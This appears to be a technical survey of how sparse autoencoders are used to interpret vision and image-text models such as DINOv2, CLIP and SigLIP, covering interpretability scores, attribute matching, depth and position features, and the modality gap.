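SAE features have higher average scores than raw coordinates, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training, because it lacks an untrained SAE with equally sparse codes. A raw coordinate varies around some middle value, so after rescaling, most images have a weight well above zero and all pairs count about equally. Its score is then close to the average similarity of any two ImageNet photographs, whatever its top images show. This probably explains why the raw coordinates' scores hardly differ, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. SAE features are zero on most images, so their scores depend on the few images that activate them. Their higher averages do show that these images resemble each other more than random pairs do.

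The highest scores can also mislead, because a feature that is active on just two near-identical photographs scores close to 1 whether or not it represents anything general. The scale of the scores depends on the model used to measure similarity. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP instead of DINOv2, raw coordinates scored 0.48 and SAE features at the output layer averaged 0.54 to 0.62.

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement by showing people the sixteen top images for each of two features or raw coordinates and asking which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The 71 participants judged 1,000 pairs, and the majority of three answers decided each one. People chose the set with the higher score in 79% of pairs. Agreement was at least 93% when the scores differed by more than 0.5, but only 66% when they differed by 0.1 to 0.2 and 56% when they differed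 by less than 0.1. Two randomly chosen features will often be that close, so the score is better at separating very clear features from very unclear ones than at ranking typical ones.

Participants saw only the top images for each feature, so the study didn't test images where the feature has a lower weight. It also asked about similarity, and images can share a concept without being similar overall. A feature for "red" that is active on cars, flowers and coats would be easy to name, but it would get a low score because the images differ in most other ways.

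*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared the monosemanticity score with an automated score across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, and found no correlation. For the automated score, a language model describes a feature and then predicts its weights from the description. The monosemanticity scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, and the sparsest SAE had the lowest score for every model and dataset, which is the pattern the printed formula would produce. If the study used that formula, its monosemanticity scores mostly reflect how often features are active, and the lack of correlation isn't evidence against the corrected score.

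### Matching features to labelled attributes

A more direct approach starts from concepts that people have already labelled. Klotz and colleagues used CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes such as bill shape or breast pattern, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on class-token embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 atoms. All but the JumpReLU SAEs used K = 32.

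For this test, a feature counts as active on an image if its weight is above zero. For each attribute, one-to-one matching picks the feature with the highest F1. If P is the share of active images that have the label, and R is the share of labelled images on which the feature is active, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For example, if 100 images have the label "striped breast" and a feature is active on 80 images, 60 of which have that label, then P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67.

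One-to-one matching is unfair to an SAE that has split a concept among several features. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each attribute to a small group, which counts as active if any of its features is:

1. Start with all the images that have the label.
2. Find the feature that best matches these images, using a version of F1 that favours a high P.
3. Add it to the group if this raises the group's F1, and stop if it doesn't.
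4. Remove the images on which the new feature is active, and return to step 2 with the labelled images that are left.

In the example, the feature misses 40 striped birds. If a second feature is active on 30 of these and nothing else, the pair covers 90 of the 100 striped birds with 20 false positives, and F1 rises to 0.86. Klotz and colleagues limited groups to three features because the scores improved little beyond that. Without a tight limit, half the bird attributes needed no more than five features. They suspect that an attribute that needs more than ten has not really been learned.

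Larger dictionaries have more features that could match a concept by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Their matching ignores how large a weight is, which penalises a feature that represents one concept with small weights and another with large ones. They intend this penalty because they consider such a feature a failure to separate the two concepts.

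### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can seem to match "sports ball" when it actually responds to tennis courts. Checking this requires pairs of pictures that show the same court with and without the ball. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of this kind with the image editor Flux2. For synCUB, they changed one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, using a second photograph as a guide. For synCOCO, they removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. People reviewed every scene pair but only some of the bird pairs. In a blind recheck, they rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the classifier had passed, so roughly one bird pair in ten may be faulty.

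The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features follow the edit:

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

For each pair of pictures, the group matched to the added attribute gets 1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off and 0 if the edit doesn't change it. Δadd is the average over all pairs, and Δrem is the same average for the group matched to the removed attribute. Suppose ten edits change a solid breast to a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in four pairs and off in one, so Δadd is 0.3. The "solid" group switches off in five pairs and never switches on, so Δrem is −0.5. The TAPAScore is Δadd − Δrem, which is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8.

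A perfect score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, where nothing is added and Δadd is set to zero, so scores from the two sets are not comparable. Partial responses also don't affect the score, so if removing a horse halves the weight of a "horse" feature, that counts as no change.

A useful feature should also stay the same when an edit concerns something else. The groups for unedited attributes changed state in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues regard these rates as low, but about one unrelated group in five still switched on or off for the bird images in synCUB, perhaps partly because the editor changed more than it should have.

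### Can the scores detect an untrained SAE?

An interpretability score should drop when the features are meaningless. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings with two controls: a TopK SAE that kept its random starting weights, and random activations unrelated to the images. The matching scores fell clearly for both controls, with TAPAScore falling to almost zero, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed on either dataset. Another score, which measures how well an SAE's codes preserve the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

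The monosemanticity result is consistent with the clear gap that Pach and colleagues found on ImageNet. They used dense coordinates as their baseline, whereas an untrained SAE produces sparse codes, as a trained one does. Its features pick out images that lie far along random directions, and such images may resemble each other even when the SAE is untrained. The choice of images probably matters too, since any two photographs in a bird collection are fairly similar. Klotz and colleagues also averaged the score over all features, while Pach and colleagues designed it to judge individual features. The score may still help to find the clearest features in a trained SAE, but a high average isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned anything.

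### More atoms, better matches, weaker responses

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features for every SAE variant, which fits the idea that SAEs often spread a concept over several atoms. The effect of dictionary size was less uniform. The table shows the results for CLIP embeddings of birds:

| Variant | Atoms at the best match | Response to edits as the dictionary grows |
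|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | 512 | rises and falls with the match |
| Matryoshka | 256 | rises and falls with the match |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly steady for groups |

The large TopK dictionaries matched the labels best but responded poorly to the edits. On the COCO scenes, label matches improved for all variants up to about 512 to 1,024 atoms and then levelled off. The response to edits declined in larger dictionaries for every variant except Matryoshka, which peaked at 2,048 atoms but scored lower overall. Across all the SAEs, better label matches correlated with stronger responses to edits for the birds. For the scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

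The "sports ball" case shows how a feature can match a concept's labels better than it responds to the concept's removal. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 atoms, the four top images of the matched feature all had to do with tennis, but at least one showed no ball. If the feature represents tennis, it would match many of the ball labels and stay active when an editor removes the ball. Small datasets may also contribute to such mismatches. For two of the variants, reconstruction of CUB embeddings got worse as the dictionary grew, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

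Their advice to use medium-sized dictionaries is based on narrow evidence. Their largest dictionary had about four or five atoms per CLIP coordinate, while other researchers often use eight or more and train on far more images. The declines were milder for DINOv2, where the Matryoshka SAE's response to bird edits kept improving up to the largest size. The best size may also differ for the successors of CLIP and DINOv2.

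All the SAEs scored lower than a supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings with the labels for one attribute. The embeddings therefore contain information about the attributes that neither single features nor groups of three features isolate. Some gap is expected, because a probe can use every coordinate and learns from the labels, while the SAEs were trained without them. In the bird collection, the gap was wide for every SAE variant.

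### Features that nobody labelled

The labels can also cause a low match. Klotz and colleagues found that three of the four top birds for the features matched to "orange upperparts" lacked the label. All four had orange feathers, but those three had them on the underside, so the features captured the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", one of the top birds was striped but wrongly labelled. For "purple underparts", none of the top four birds had the attribute, probably because it is so rare in the collection that the SAE never learned it. The matching score can't distinguish between a broader concept, a labelling error and a missing feature.

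More generally, labels cover only what somebody thought to record, so a feature without a match may still represent something real. With 312 attributes and at most three features for each, no more than 936 features can have a match, which leaves at least three quarters of a 4,096-feature dictionary unmatched. With COCO's 80 object labels, the limit is 240 features, and at least 94% of that dictionary is unmatched. The matching score therefore measures how many labelled concepts have features, but not how much of the dictionary represents concepts. Two SAEs could score the same even if the unmatched features of one were clear and those of the other were noise.

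Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features capture backgrounds or low-level patterns that the vision model relies on. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If a person can recognise the pattern, such as a blurred hedge or a certain angle of light, once it is pointed out, the feature is a concept missing from the labels. A feature that nobody can describe may still matter to the model, but it isn't a concept in the sense used here.

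The prediction test in *From Activation to Intervention* doesn't require attribute labels, so researchers could use it on unmatched features, with people in place of the language model. A person who has understood a feature from examples should be able to tell which of two new images activates it more.

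## What have learned dictionaries shown about models trained on images alone?

A model trained without labels may have learned concepts that no collection of labelled photographs covers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* looks for such concepts in DINOv2 by identifying which features of a very large dictionary matter for three tasks: naming the main object in a picture, segmentation (assigning each region to a category) and estimating the distance to each part of the scene. The findings may not hold for DINOv2's successor, DINOv3.

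### Linking 32,000 atoms to tasks

The version of DINOv2 in the study computes 261 embeddings of 768 numbers each for every image. Of these, 256 belong to patches, one is the class token and four are registers, which are extra vectors that give the model room for information about the whole image.

The dictionary has 32,000 atoms, each a weighted average of 128,000 cluster centres. Its BatchTopK encoder allows eight non-zero weights per embedding. After 50 passes through ImageNet, R² was above 88%. The researchers chose an archetypal dictionary for its stability, although Brzozowski and Chung later questioned where that stability comes from.

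For each task, the researchers used a linear probe, which multiplies an embedding h by a vector w to get a score. Replacing h with its reconstruction splits the score into one contribution per atom:

h · w ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (Dᵢ · w)

The importance of an atom is its average weight times its dot product with w. For example, an atom with an average weight of 0.02 and a dot product of 3 has an importance of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 of an atom with an average weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.1. The split is exact except for what the SAE fails to reconstruct. It describes what a probe can read from DINOv2's embeddings, but not how DINOv2 computes them.

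Classification used the widest range of atoms and depth estimation the narrowest, probably because a classifier with 1,000 classes has many more output vectors. The 100 most important atoms for each task were also more similar to one another than 100 random atoms were. *Into the Rabbit Hull* interprets this as a sign that each task uses its own small subspace. But the selection itself produces some similarity, since atoms with large dot products with the same few vectors must partly point the same way. A comparison with atoms selected in the same way for arbitrary vectors would test whether this explains the result.

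### Features that are active away from the object

For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was inactive on the animal but active on many patches around it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* calls these "Elsewhere" features and reports them for a wide range of classes. Unlike a background feature, such as one for grass, an Elsewhere feature is active only when the animal is in the image.

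To find out what such a feature depends on, the researchers covered random parts of a picture and recomputed the feature's weight, repeating this 8,000 times per explanation. A pixel's importance is the average weight over all the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. By this measure, the animal was the most important region, even though the feature was active elsewhere.

The researchers describe this as a learned negation, roughly "the object is in the picture, but not here". It could help a classifier that uses the class token and the average of all patch embeddings, because the background patches would still provide evidence for "rabbit" if a bush hid most of the rabbit.

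A simpler possible explanation is that attention copies the information that the image contains a rabbit to every patch. On the rabbit's own patches, the encoder may drop this general feature because it also has to represent ears, fur and eyes with only about eight atoms per patch. Or more specific atoms may have absorbed the feature, as "mammal" absorbed "animal" in the earlier example. In either case, the gap on the rabbit would come from the SAE, and DINOv2 itself would contain no negation.

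The masking test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the feature would depend on the animal under either one. One could instead train a probe on background patches to detect whether the picture contains a rabbit, then apply it to the rabbit's patches. If the probe still worked there, the information would be present in those patches too, and the SAE would have left it out of the code.

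Elsewhere features also show that labelling features by the patches where they are active can be misleading. A map of these patches would suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them, when the feature depends on the rabbit.

### Borders and depth

The 50 most important features for segmentation were all active along outlines, such as those of animal ears, towers or sea urchin spines. This makes sense because segmentation requires finding where one object ends and another begins. The features' atoms also formed a tight group in the dictionary.

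For depth, the researchers altered pictures in five ways and measured how the 100 most important features reacted. The features fell into three main groups:

| Depth cue | Alterations that affect it most | What the features respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | warping, and filtering that keeps only fine detail | lines that converge in the distance |
| Shadow | median filtering, which smooths away soft shading | gradual changes in light, cast shadows |
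| Change in detail | blurring and median filtering | sharp areas next to blurred ones, or textured next to smooth |

People can use the same cues to judge distance with one eye. DINOv2's training never included depth measurements, so it must have learned them from ordinary pictures. The evidence is stronger than for the border features because the researchers altered the pictures instead of only looking at examples. The boundaries between the groups are less certain, because many features reacted to several alterations and the groups come from a two-dimensional UMAP map, which doesn't preserve large distances reliably.

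In their work on archetypal SAEs, Fel and colleagues had already found a possible depth feature in a dictionary of 16,000 atoms for DINOv2. It was active on the shadows of dogs, and they suggest that it helps with judging depth. Another feature was active along the edges of flower petals, like a border feature for one kind of object.

A third feature was active on barbers but not on their clients. Since both are people, the patch embeddings seem to reflect a person's role in the scene as well as their appearance. But the feature might instead respond to scissors or to someone standing behind a chair. Pictures of barbers without clients, or of clients standing up, would help distinguish these explanations. All three features are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common such features are.

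### Registers and position

*Into the Rabbit Hull* also measured where each feature is active by averaging its weight at each of the 261 positions over 1.4 million images. Most features were not tied to particular positions. Only one feature was active exclusively on the class token, and it was active in every image, so it provides little information about what is in the picture. Hundreds were active only on registers.

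The images on which the register features were active shared properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion or artistic style, rather than a particular object. The class token may still carry such information through atoms that are also active on patches or registers. These interpretations are based on looking at images. A more direct test would be to add blur to a sharp photograph and check whether the "blur" feature becomes active.

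Three features were active across the whole dataset, with low weights, and they mark whether an embedding comes from the left, right or bottom of the image. DINOv2's embeddings thus combine a few features that are nearly always active with thousands that rarely are. A strict limit on the number of atoms suits only the rarely active features.

To see how DINOv2 represents position, the researchers trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict an embedding's position in the image. Its accuracy was almost perfect up to layer 8 of 12, then collapsed. The vectors it used for each position spread over many dimensions in early layers but lay close to a plane in the last ones. Early layers therefore seem to identify each position separately, while later layers keep something like a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The average embedding at each position showed the same compression, so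 the result doesn't depend on the classifier.

Within a single image, neighbouring patches of the same object have similar embeddings, and the embeddings change gradually across the picture. Removing the directions that encode position did not eliminate this smoothness.

### Opposed and crowded atoms

Some pairs of atoms point in almost exactly opposite directions. One pair separates white shirts from black ones, and another separates left from right. The SAE probably needs both atoms in a pair because its weights can't be negative. If DINOv2 represents brightness along a single axis, with dark at −1 and bright at +1, an atom for "bright" can't rebuild a dark embedding, so the SAE needs another atom for the negative half. A search for similar atoms would miss these pairs because it would rank the opposite atom last.

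The dictionary is also more crowded than it would be under the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which atoms are nearly perpendicular. For comparison, the researchers computed 32,000 directions spread almost as evenly as possible in 768 dimensions. The largest absolute cosine between any two was only 0.066. The learned atoms were more crowded than these directions, and more crowded than random ones.

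*Into the Rabbit Hull* treats the crowding as evidence about DINOv2, but the choice of an archetypal dictionary probably contributes to it. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, the closest atoms were more alike in the relaxed archetypal SAE than in the TopK SAE. The closest TopK atoms were still much more alike than random directions would be, so some of the crowding is probably real. Training a TopK dictionary of the same size would show how much.

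How often two atoms are active together explains little of the dictionary's geometry. Its correlation with how similar their directions are was only 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation.

### From attention to regions

The gradual changes between patches led the researchers to propose that embeddings are sums of weighted averages. They derive this from how attention works:

1. Each attention head turns every embedding in the image into a value vector v. To update a patch, it gives each value vector a weight α. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the head's output is a weighted average and lies in the convex hull of the value vectors.
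2. A matrix W then transforms the output. Transforming an average gives the same result as averaging the transformed vectors, so the output now lies in the convex hull of the transformed value vectors.
3. The layer adds up the outputs of all heads:

y = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕⱼ Wₕ vₕⱼ

Here h indexes the heads and j indexes the value vectors. The Minkowski sum of several shapes is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each shape. The output y always lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' convex hulls.

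Suppose one head averages between "fox" at (0, 0) and "rabbit" at (2, 0), and another between "white" at (0, 0) and "brown" at (0, 1). The sum of their outputs can be any point in a rectangle two units wide and one high. An embedding that is three quarters rabbit and half brown lies at (1.5, 0.5). No embedding can lie beyond the "rabbit" edge, but an ordinary SAE can give its "rabbit" atom any weight.

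The Minkowski representation hypothesis generalises this example. It holds that a model has a large set of landmarks, divided into groups for things like animals, colours or positions. Each embedding is a sum of weighted averages of landmarks, one from each of a few groups. A concept is then a landmark or the region around it, instead of a direction. Archetypal analysis corresponds to the special case with one group. DINOv2's training also makes landmarks plausible, because it compares the student and teacher networks through their scores on 128,000 learned prototypes for whole images and another 128,000 for hidden patches.

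But the derivation doesn't establish the hypothesis. An attention head computes its value vectors from the current picture, so each picture has its own convex hulls. For "rabbit" to be a concept, its landmark would have to stay roughly the same across pictures, and nothing in the derivation guarantees that. The derivation also covers only attention, while each layer includes a feed-forward network and normalisation steps. *Into the Rabbit Hull* points out that the normalisation preserves weighted averages only if its scale is held fixed.

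The paper offers three supporting observations, which it describes as compatible evidence, not proof. The first is that straight lines between two embeddings quickly moved away from real data, while paths made of short steps between neighbouring embeddings stayed close to it. Those paths were almost certain to stay close, because each step starts and ends at a real embedding. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The straight-line result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different inputs use different groups of landmarks, as the paper proposes, or if the data fill the shape only sparsely.

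The researchers also fitted archetypal analysis to each image separately. With only about ten archetypes per image, it matched the SAE's reconstruction error, which shows that the embeddings within an image vary in few dimensions. The comparison favors archetypal analysis, though, because the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Weighted averages of ten archetypes cover at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components per image would do at least as well. To support the hypothesis, archetypal analysis would need to come close to PCA's error despite its stricter constraints.

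The archetypes formed groups whose members tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. The SAE's features showed no such clear groups. The SAE may obscure them, or the groups may depend on the method used to find them.

The researchers therefore don't claim to have refuted the linear hypothesis. Steering, or pushing an embedding towards a concept and observing the effect, could be a better test. If "rabbit" is a landmark, the effect should stop growing once the embedding reaches it. The researchers suggest that this could explain why steering often stops helping or backfires when the push is too strong, but they report no steering experiment. Later layers might also limit the effect if "rabbit" is an ordinary direction, so the test would have to measure where the effect peaks.

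Even if the hypothesis is correct, one layer's embeddings aren't enough to identify the groups. The rectangle in the example is the sum of a horizontal segment of length 2 and a vertical one of length 1, but it is also the sum of two horizontal segments of length 1 and the same vertical one, which would mean three groups instead of two. The paper therefore suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to find the groups.

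### Curve detectors in an older network

SAE studies of vision models began with simpler features. InceptionV1 is a convolutional image classifier from 2014, trained with class labels and now outdated. Researchers had found neurons in it that respond to curves at particular angles, but some angles had no neuron. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the model's early layers and tested them on artificial curves of different angles and radii. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to several of the missing angles, which the model had encoded across multiple neurons.

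Another neuron responded to curves at two very different angles. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each angle and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the mixed feature weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the mixed feature was a fault of the SAE. The tests with artificial curves are better evidence than the top-activating images alone, because only the angle and radius of the curves change. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic count.

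InceptionV1 processes some layers in parallel branches, and the SAEs for the later of these early layers covered only one branch each. Gorton later found that many features spread over several branches, so these SAEs had captured the layers' features incompletely. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined how features are distributed across branches and also found some that spread across layers.

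### Categories in DINOv2's layers

*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted SAEs at every layer of DINOv2 and compared their features with ImageNet's category tree, in which "spaniel" belongs to "dog" and "dog" to "animal". Features in later layers reflected the tree, although DINOv2 was trained without the category names. In early layers, the class token carried no information about the tree. But related animals tend to look alike, so a model could match much of the tree by grouping pictures by appearance. Pairs that look alike but belong to distant branches, such as dolphins and sharks, would be a stricter test.

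### One code for three models

Dictionaries trained separately on different models are hard to compare, because their atoms have different meanings and lengths. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single SAE for three models: DINOv2, SigLIP's image encoder, and a Vision Transformer (ViT) trained as a classifier. Each model has its own encoder and dictionary of 6,144 atoms, but the three share one code, so feature 100 has an atom in each dictionary.

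In each training step, the method picks one of the three models at random, encodes its patch embeddings, and uses the resulting code to reconstruct all three models' embeddings of the same images. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors, so a feature lowers it most if it helps reconstruct the other models' embeddings.

The code reconstructed each model best from its own embeddings, but R² was also positive from one model to another. The table shows R² on ImageNet with two measures of overlap. The first is how often, when a feature is active for one model, it is active for all three on the same patch. The second is the share of atoms with a cosine above 0.5 to their partners in an ordinary SAE trained on that model alone:

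| Model | R² | Active in all three models | Atoms with a partner in a separate SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.77 | 27% | 26% |
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 34% | 23% |
| ViT | 0.59 | 33% | 38% |

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds shared features that separate SAEs miss. That may be true, but some features may lack a match only because the separate SAEs started from different random seeds. Estimating the effect of the seed would require measuring the share of atoms that match between two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds.

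Over 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. Another large group had an entropy score of around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that a feature would get if it were active equally often in two models and never in the third. A feature can be active equally often in all three models but on different inputs. Among the roughly 100 most important features, those active for one model were active for all three more than half the time, but this overlap fell gradually for less important features.

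A feature's importance for reconstruction correlated with how often all three models activated it together (0.63 overall and 0.89 among the features they shared most often). Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of the correlation arises because features active on more patches tend to score higher on both measures. Dividing by how often each feature is active would give a fairer result.

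Few features belonged almost entirely to one model. Those specific to DINOv2 responded to converging lines, tilted views, surfaces sloping uphill and the corners of boxes. One of those specific to SigLIP responded to both star shapes and printed letters from the word "star". The difference may arise because DINOv2 was trained on different crops of the same image, which could favour features for shape and viewpoint.

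These DINOv2 features resemble the perspective cues in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which came from a different kind of dictionary. Thasarathan and colleagues looked for features that the other models lacked, while *Into the Rabbit Hull* looked for features that a depth probe used. The agreement makes it less likely that the perspective features are an artifact of one SAE, although Fel and Kowal worked on both studies.

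## What have learned dictionaries shown about models that embed images and text together?

CLIP-type models embed images and captions in one space, but the two kinds of embedding lie in different parts of it. Partly for this reason, SAEs trained on both have often learned separate features for images and for text, rather than, for example, a single "rabbit" feature that is active both on photographs of rabbits and on sentences about them.

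### The modality gap

Image embeddings fill one narrow cone and text embeddings fill another, with no overlap between them. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) credit Liang and colleagues with describing this separation, called the modality gap, in 2022.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates. The first stands for "rabbit" and the second for "car", while the third is 0.6 for every image and −0.6 for every caption:

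- rabbit photo: (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- car photo: (0, 0.8, 0.6)
- "a rabbit": (0.8, 0, −0.6)
- "a car": (0, 0.8, −0.6)

All four vectors have length one, so their dot products are cosine similarities. The rabbit photo has a similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 to its own caption and −0.36 to the car caption, so the correct caption ranks higher. But the rabbit photo is more similar to the car photo, at 0.36, than to its own caption.

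CLIP's training compares images only with captions. In the example, the third coordinate lowers every image-caption similarity by the same 0.36. CLIP's loss depends only on the differences between these similarities, so training doesn't penalise the gap directly. The gap can cause a wrong match only if the third coordinate varies between captions. In the example, that coordinate would have to favour "a car" by more than 0.64 for the rabbit photo to match that caption.

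On image-caption pairs from the LAION web dataset, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding was 0.72 for CLIP, 0.97 for SigLIP and 1.08 for the newer SigLIP 2, compared with 1.2 in the example. Despite this gap, CLIP picked the right match out of 256 candidates 97% of the time. Proposed causes of the gap include the contrastive loss itself, mismatched pairs in the training data, and networks' general tendency to produce embeddings in narrow cones.

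### Features that are active for one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 (a model that learns by predicting its input piece by piece), using 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from COCO. They compared five dictionary methods and chose BatchTopK SAEs, which had a slightly better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than the others. In a SigLIP 2 dictionary, 512 of the 4,096 atoms accounted for about 99% of the total weight, and these were also the ones that reappeared in other training runs.

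For each feature they computed a modality score:

modality score = average weight on images / (average weight on images + average weight on captions)

A feature that is active only on images scores 1, and one that is active only on captions scores 0. A feature with an average weight of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.75. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that single-modality features carried almost all the weight.

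A feature that is active only on captions doesn't necessarily represent "this is text". One test of this used each atom as a classifier, by taking its dot product with every embedding and measuring how well the result separated images from captions. An accuracy of 100% means the atom points along the modality gap, and 50% means its direction is unrelated to the gap. Many heavily used atoms were close to 100%. But a substantial share of atoms, especially for CLIP and AIMv2, were close to 50%, even though most features were active for only one modality.

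Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this by the SAE's cut-off, which can turn a small difference between images and captions into a complete one. Suppose an atom's scores range from 0.05 to 0.28 on images and from 0.07 to 0.33 on captions. The ranges overlap so much that the score hardly separates the two. But if the SAE keeps only scores above 0.30, the feature is active only on captions.

An accuracy of 50% at telling images from text shows that an atom doesn't encode modality, but a meaningless direction could also score 50%. Evidence that an atom represents the same concept in both modalities has to come from matching images and captions.

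### The Bridge Score

The Bridge Score measures how far an image feature and a text feature work together. For feature i in images and feature j in captions, it is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢz′ⱼ over matched pairs) × (Dᵢ · Dⱼ)

where zᵢ is the weight of feature i in the image's code and z′ⱼ is the weight of feature j in its caption's code. The first factor is high if the two features are active on matching images and captions. The second is high if their atoms point in similar directions.

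Suppose an image feature responds to surfboards and a text feature responds to descriptions of surfing. Their weights on four matched pairs are:

| Pair | Image feature | Text feature | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average product is 0.175. If the atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the Bridge Score is 0.175 × 0.6 = 0.105. A text feature for snowboards might have an even more similar atom, but if it is inactive on the first two captions, its score with the surfboard feature is zero. A text feature with a weight of 0.8 on every caption has a higher average product, 0.28, but if its atom is almost perpendicular to the surfboard atom, with a cosine of 0.02, the score is about 0.006.

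In the real dictionaries, an image feature for surfboards had high scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions. A text feature for bananas in CLIP had high scores with image features for bananas on tables or in people's hands. So features that are active for only one modality can still help match images with captions. These are selected examples, and Papadimitriou and colleagues don't report how many single-modality features have such a partner.

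The Bridge Scores of all feature pairs add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed embeddings of images and their captions (leaving out the vector b that the SAE adds back at the end), so each score is one feature pair's share of that similarity. However, two features active on every image and every caption can have a high score without helping to find the right caption, because they raise the similarity of wrong matches just as much. Subtracting the scores for randomly shuffled image-caption pairs would correct for this.

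### Equal energy and the aligned SAE

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether a different training objective would produce more shared features. They start from the iso-energy assumption, which says that a concept shared by images and text has the same average energy in both, where energy is the squared weight:

average of zᵢ² over images = average of zᵢ² over captions

A "rabbit" feature satisfies this if its average squared weight is 0.02 on both images and captions, but not if it is 0.04 on images and 0 on captions.

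Their aligned SAE is an MP-SAE, which picks atoms one after another, with an extra term in the loss:

reconstruction error − β × (average cosine similarity between an image's code and its caption's code)

The codes for a rabbit photo and its caption have a cosine similarity of 0 if the photo uses only atom 5 and the caption uses only atom 9, and 1 if both use only atom 5. The extra term therefore rewards shared atoms. This is stricter than the assumption, because a feature can have equal energy in both modalities without being active on both an image and its matching caption.

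The factor β has to be around 0.0001. At lower values, the term had almost no effect. Above 0.001, the SAE learned features that were active on every input, which made the codes more similar without representing any concept.

Dhimoïla and colleagues trained ordinary and aligned MP-SAEs on a million LAION pairs, with eight atoms per coordinate and 20 non-zero weights. They then calculated how much of the total Bridge Score came from pairs that included at least one shared feature, divided by how much came from pairs of single-modality features. Above 1, shared features account for most of the similarity between images and captions:

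| Model | R², ordinary | R², aligned | Bridge ratio, ordinary | Bridge ratio, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.859 | 0.837 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| CLIP-L (larger) | 0.793 | 0.787 | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754 | 0.742 | 4.07 | 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP-L (larger) | 0.755 | 0.747 | 8.74 | 16.58 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 | 0.784 | 1.37 | 2.18 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. The ratio rose for every model, while R² hardly changed. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models, but that is true only for CLIP; the ratio for the others rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

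A feature counts as shared if its modality score, computed from squared weights, lies between 0.05 and 0.95. This range is broad enough to include a feature with weights four times as large on images as on captions, which would score 0.94. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, the broad range matters little in practice because most scores were close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

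### Removing the single-modality atoms

Dhimoïla and colleagues next rebuilt the embeddings from the shared atoms alone. In the three-coordinate example, this would delete the third coordinate, and the rabbit photo and its caption would both become (0.8, 0, 0). The table shows what happened on LAION with the aligned SAEs. The gap is the distance between the average image and text embeddings, and recall is how often the correct match came first among 256 candidates:

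| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.882 | 0.760 |
| CLIP-L | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.909 | 0.891 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.952 | 0.933 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| SigLIP | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

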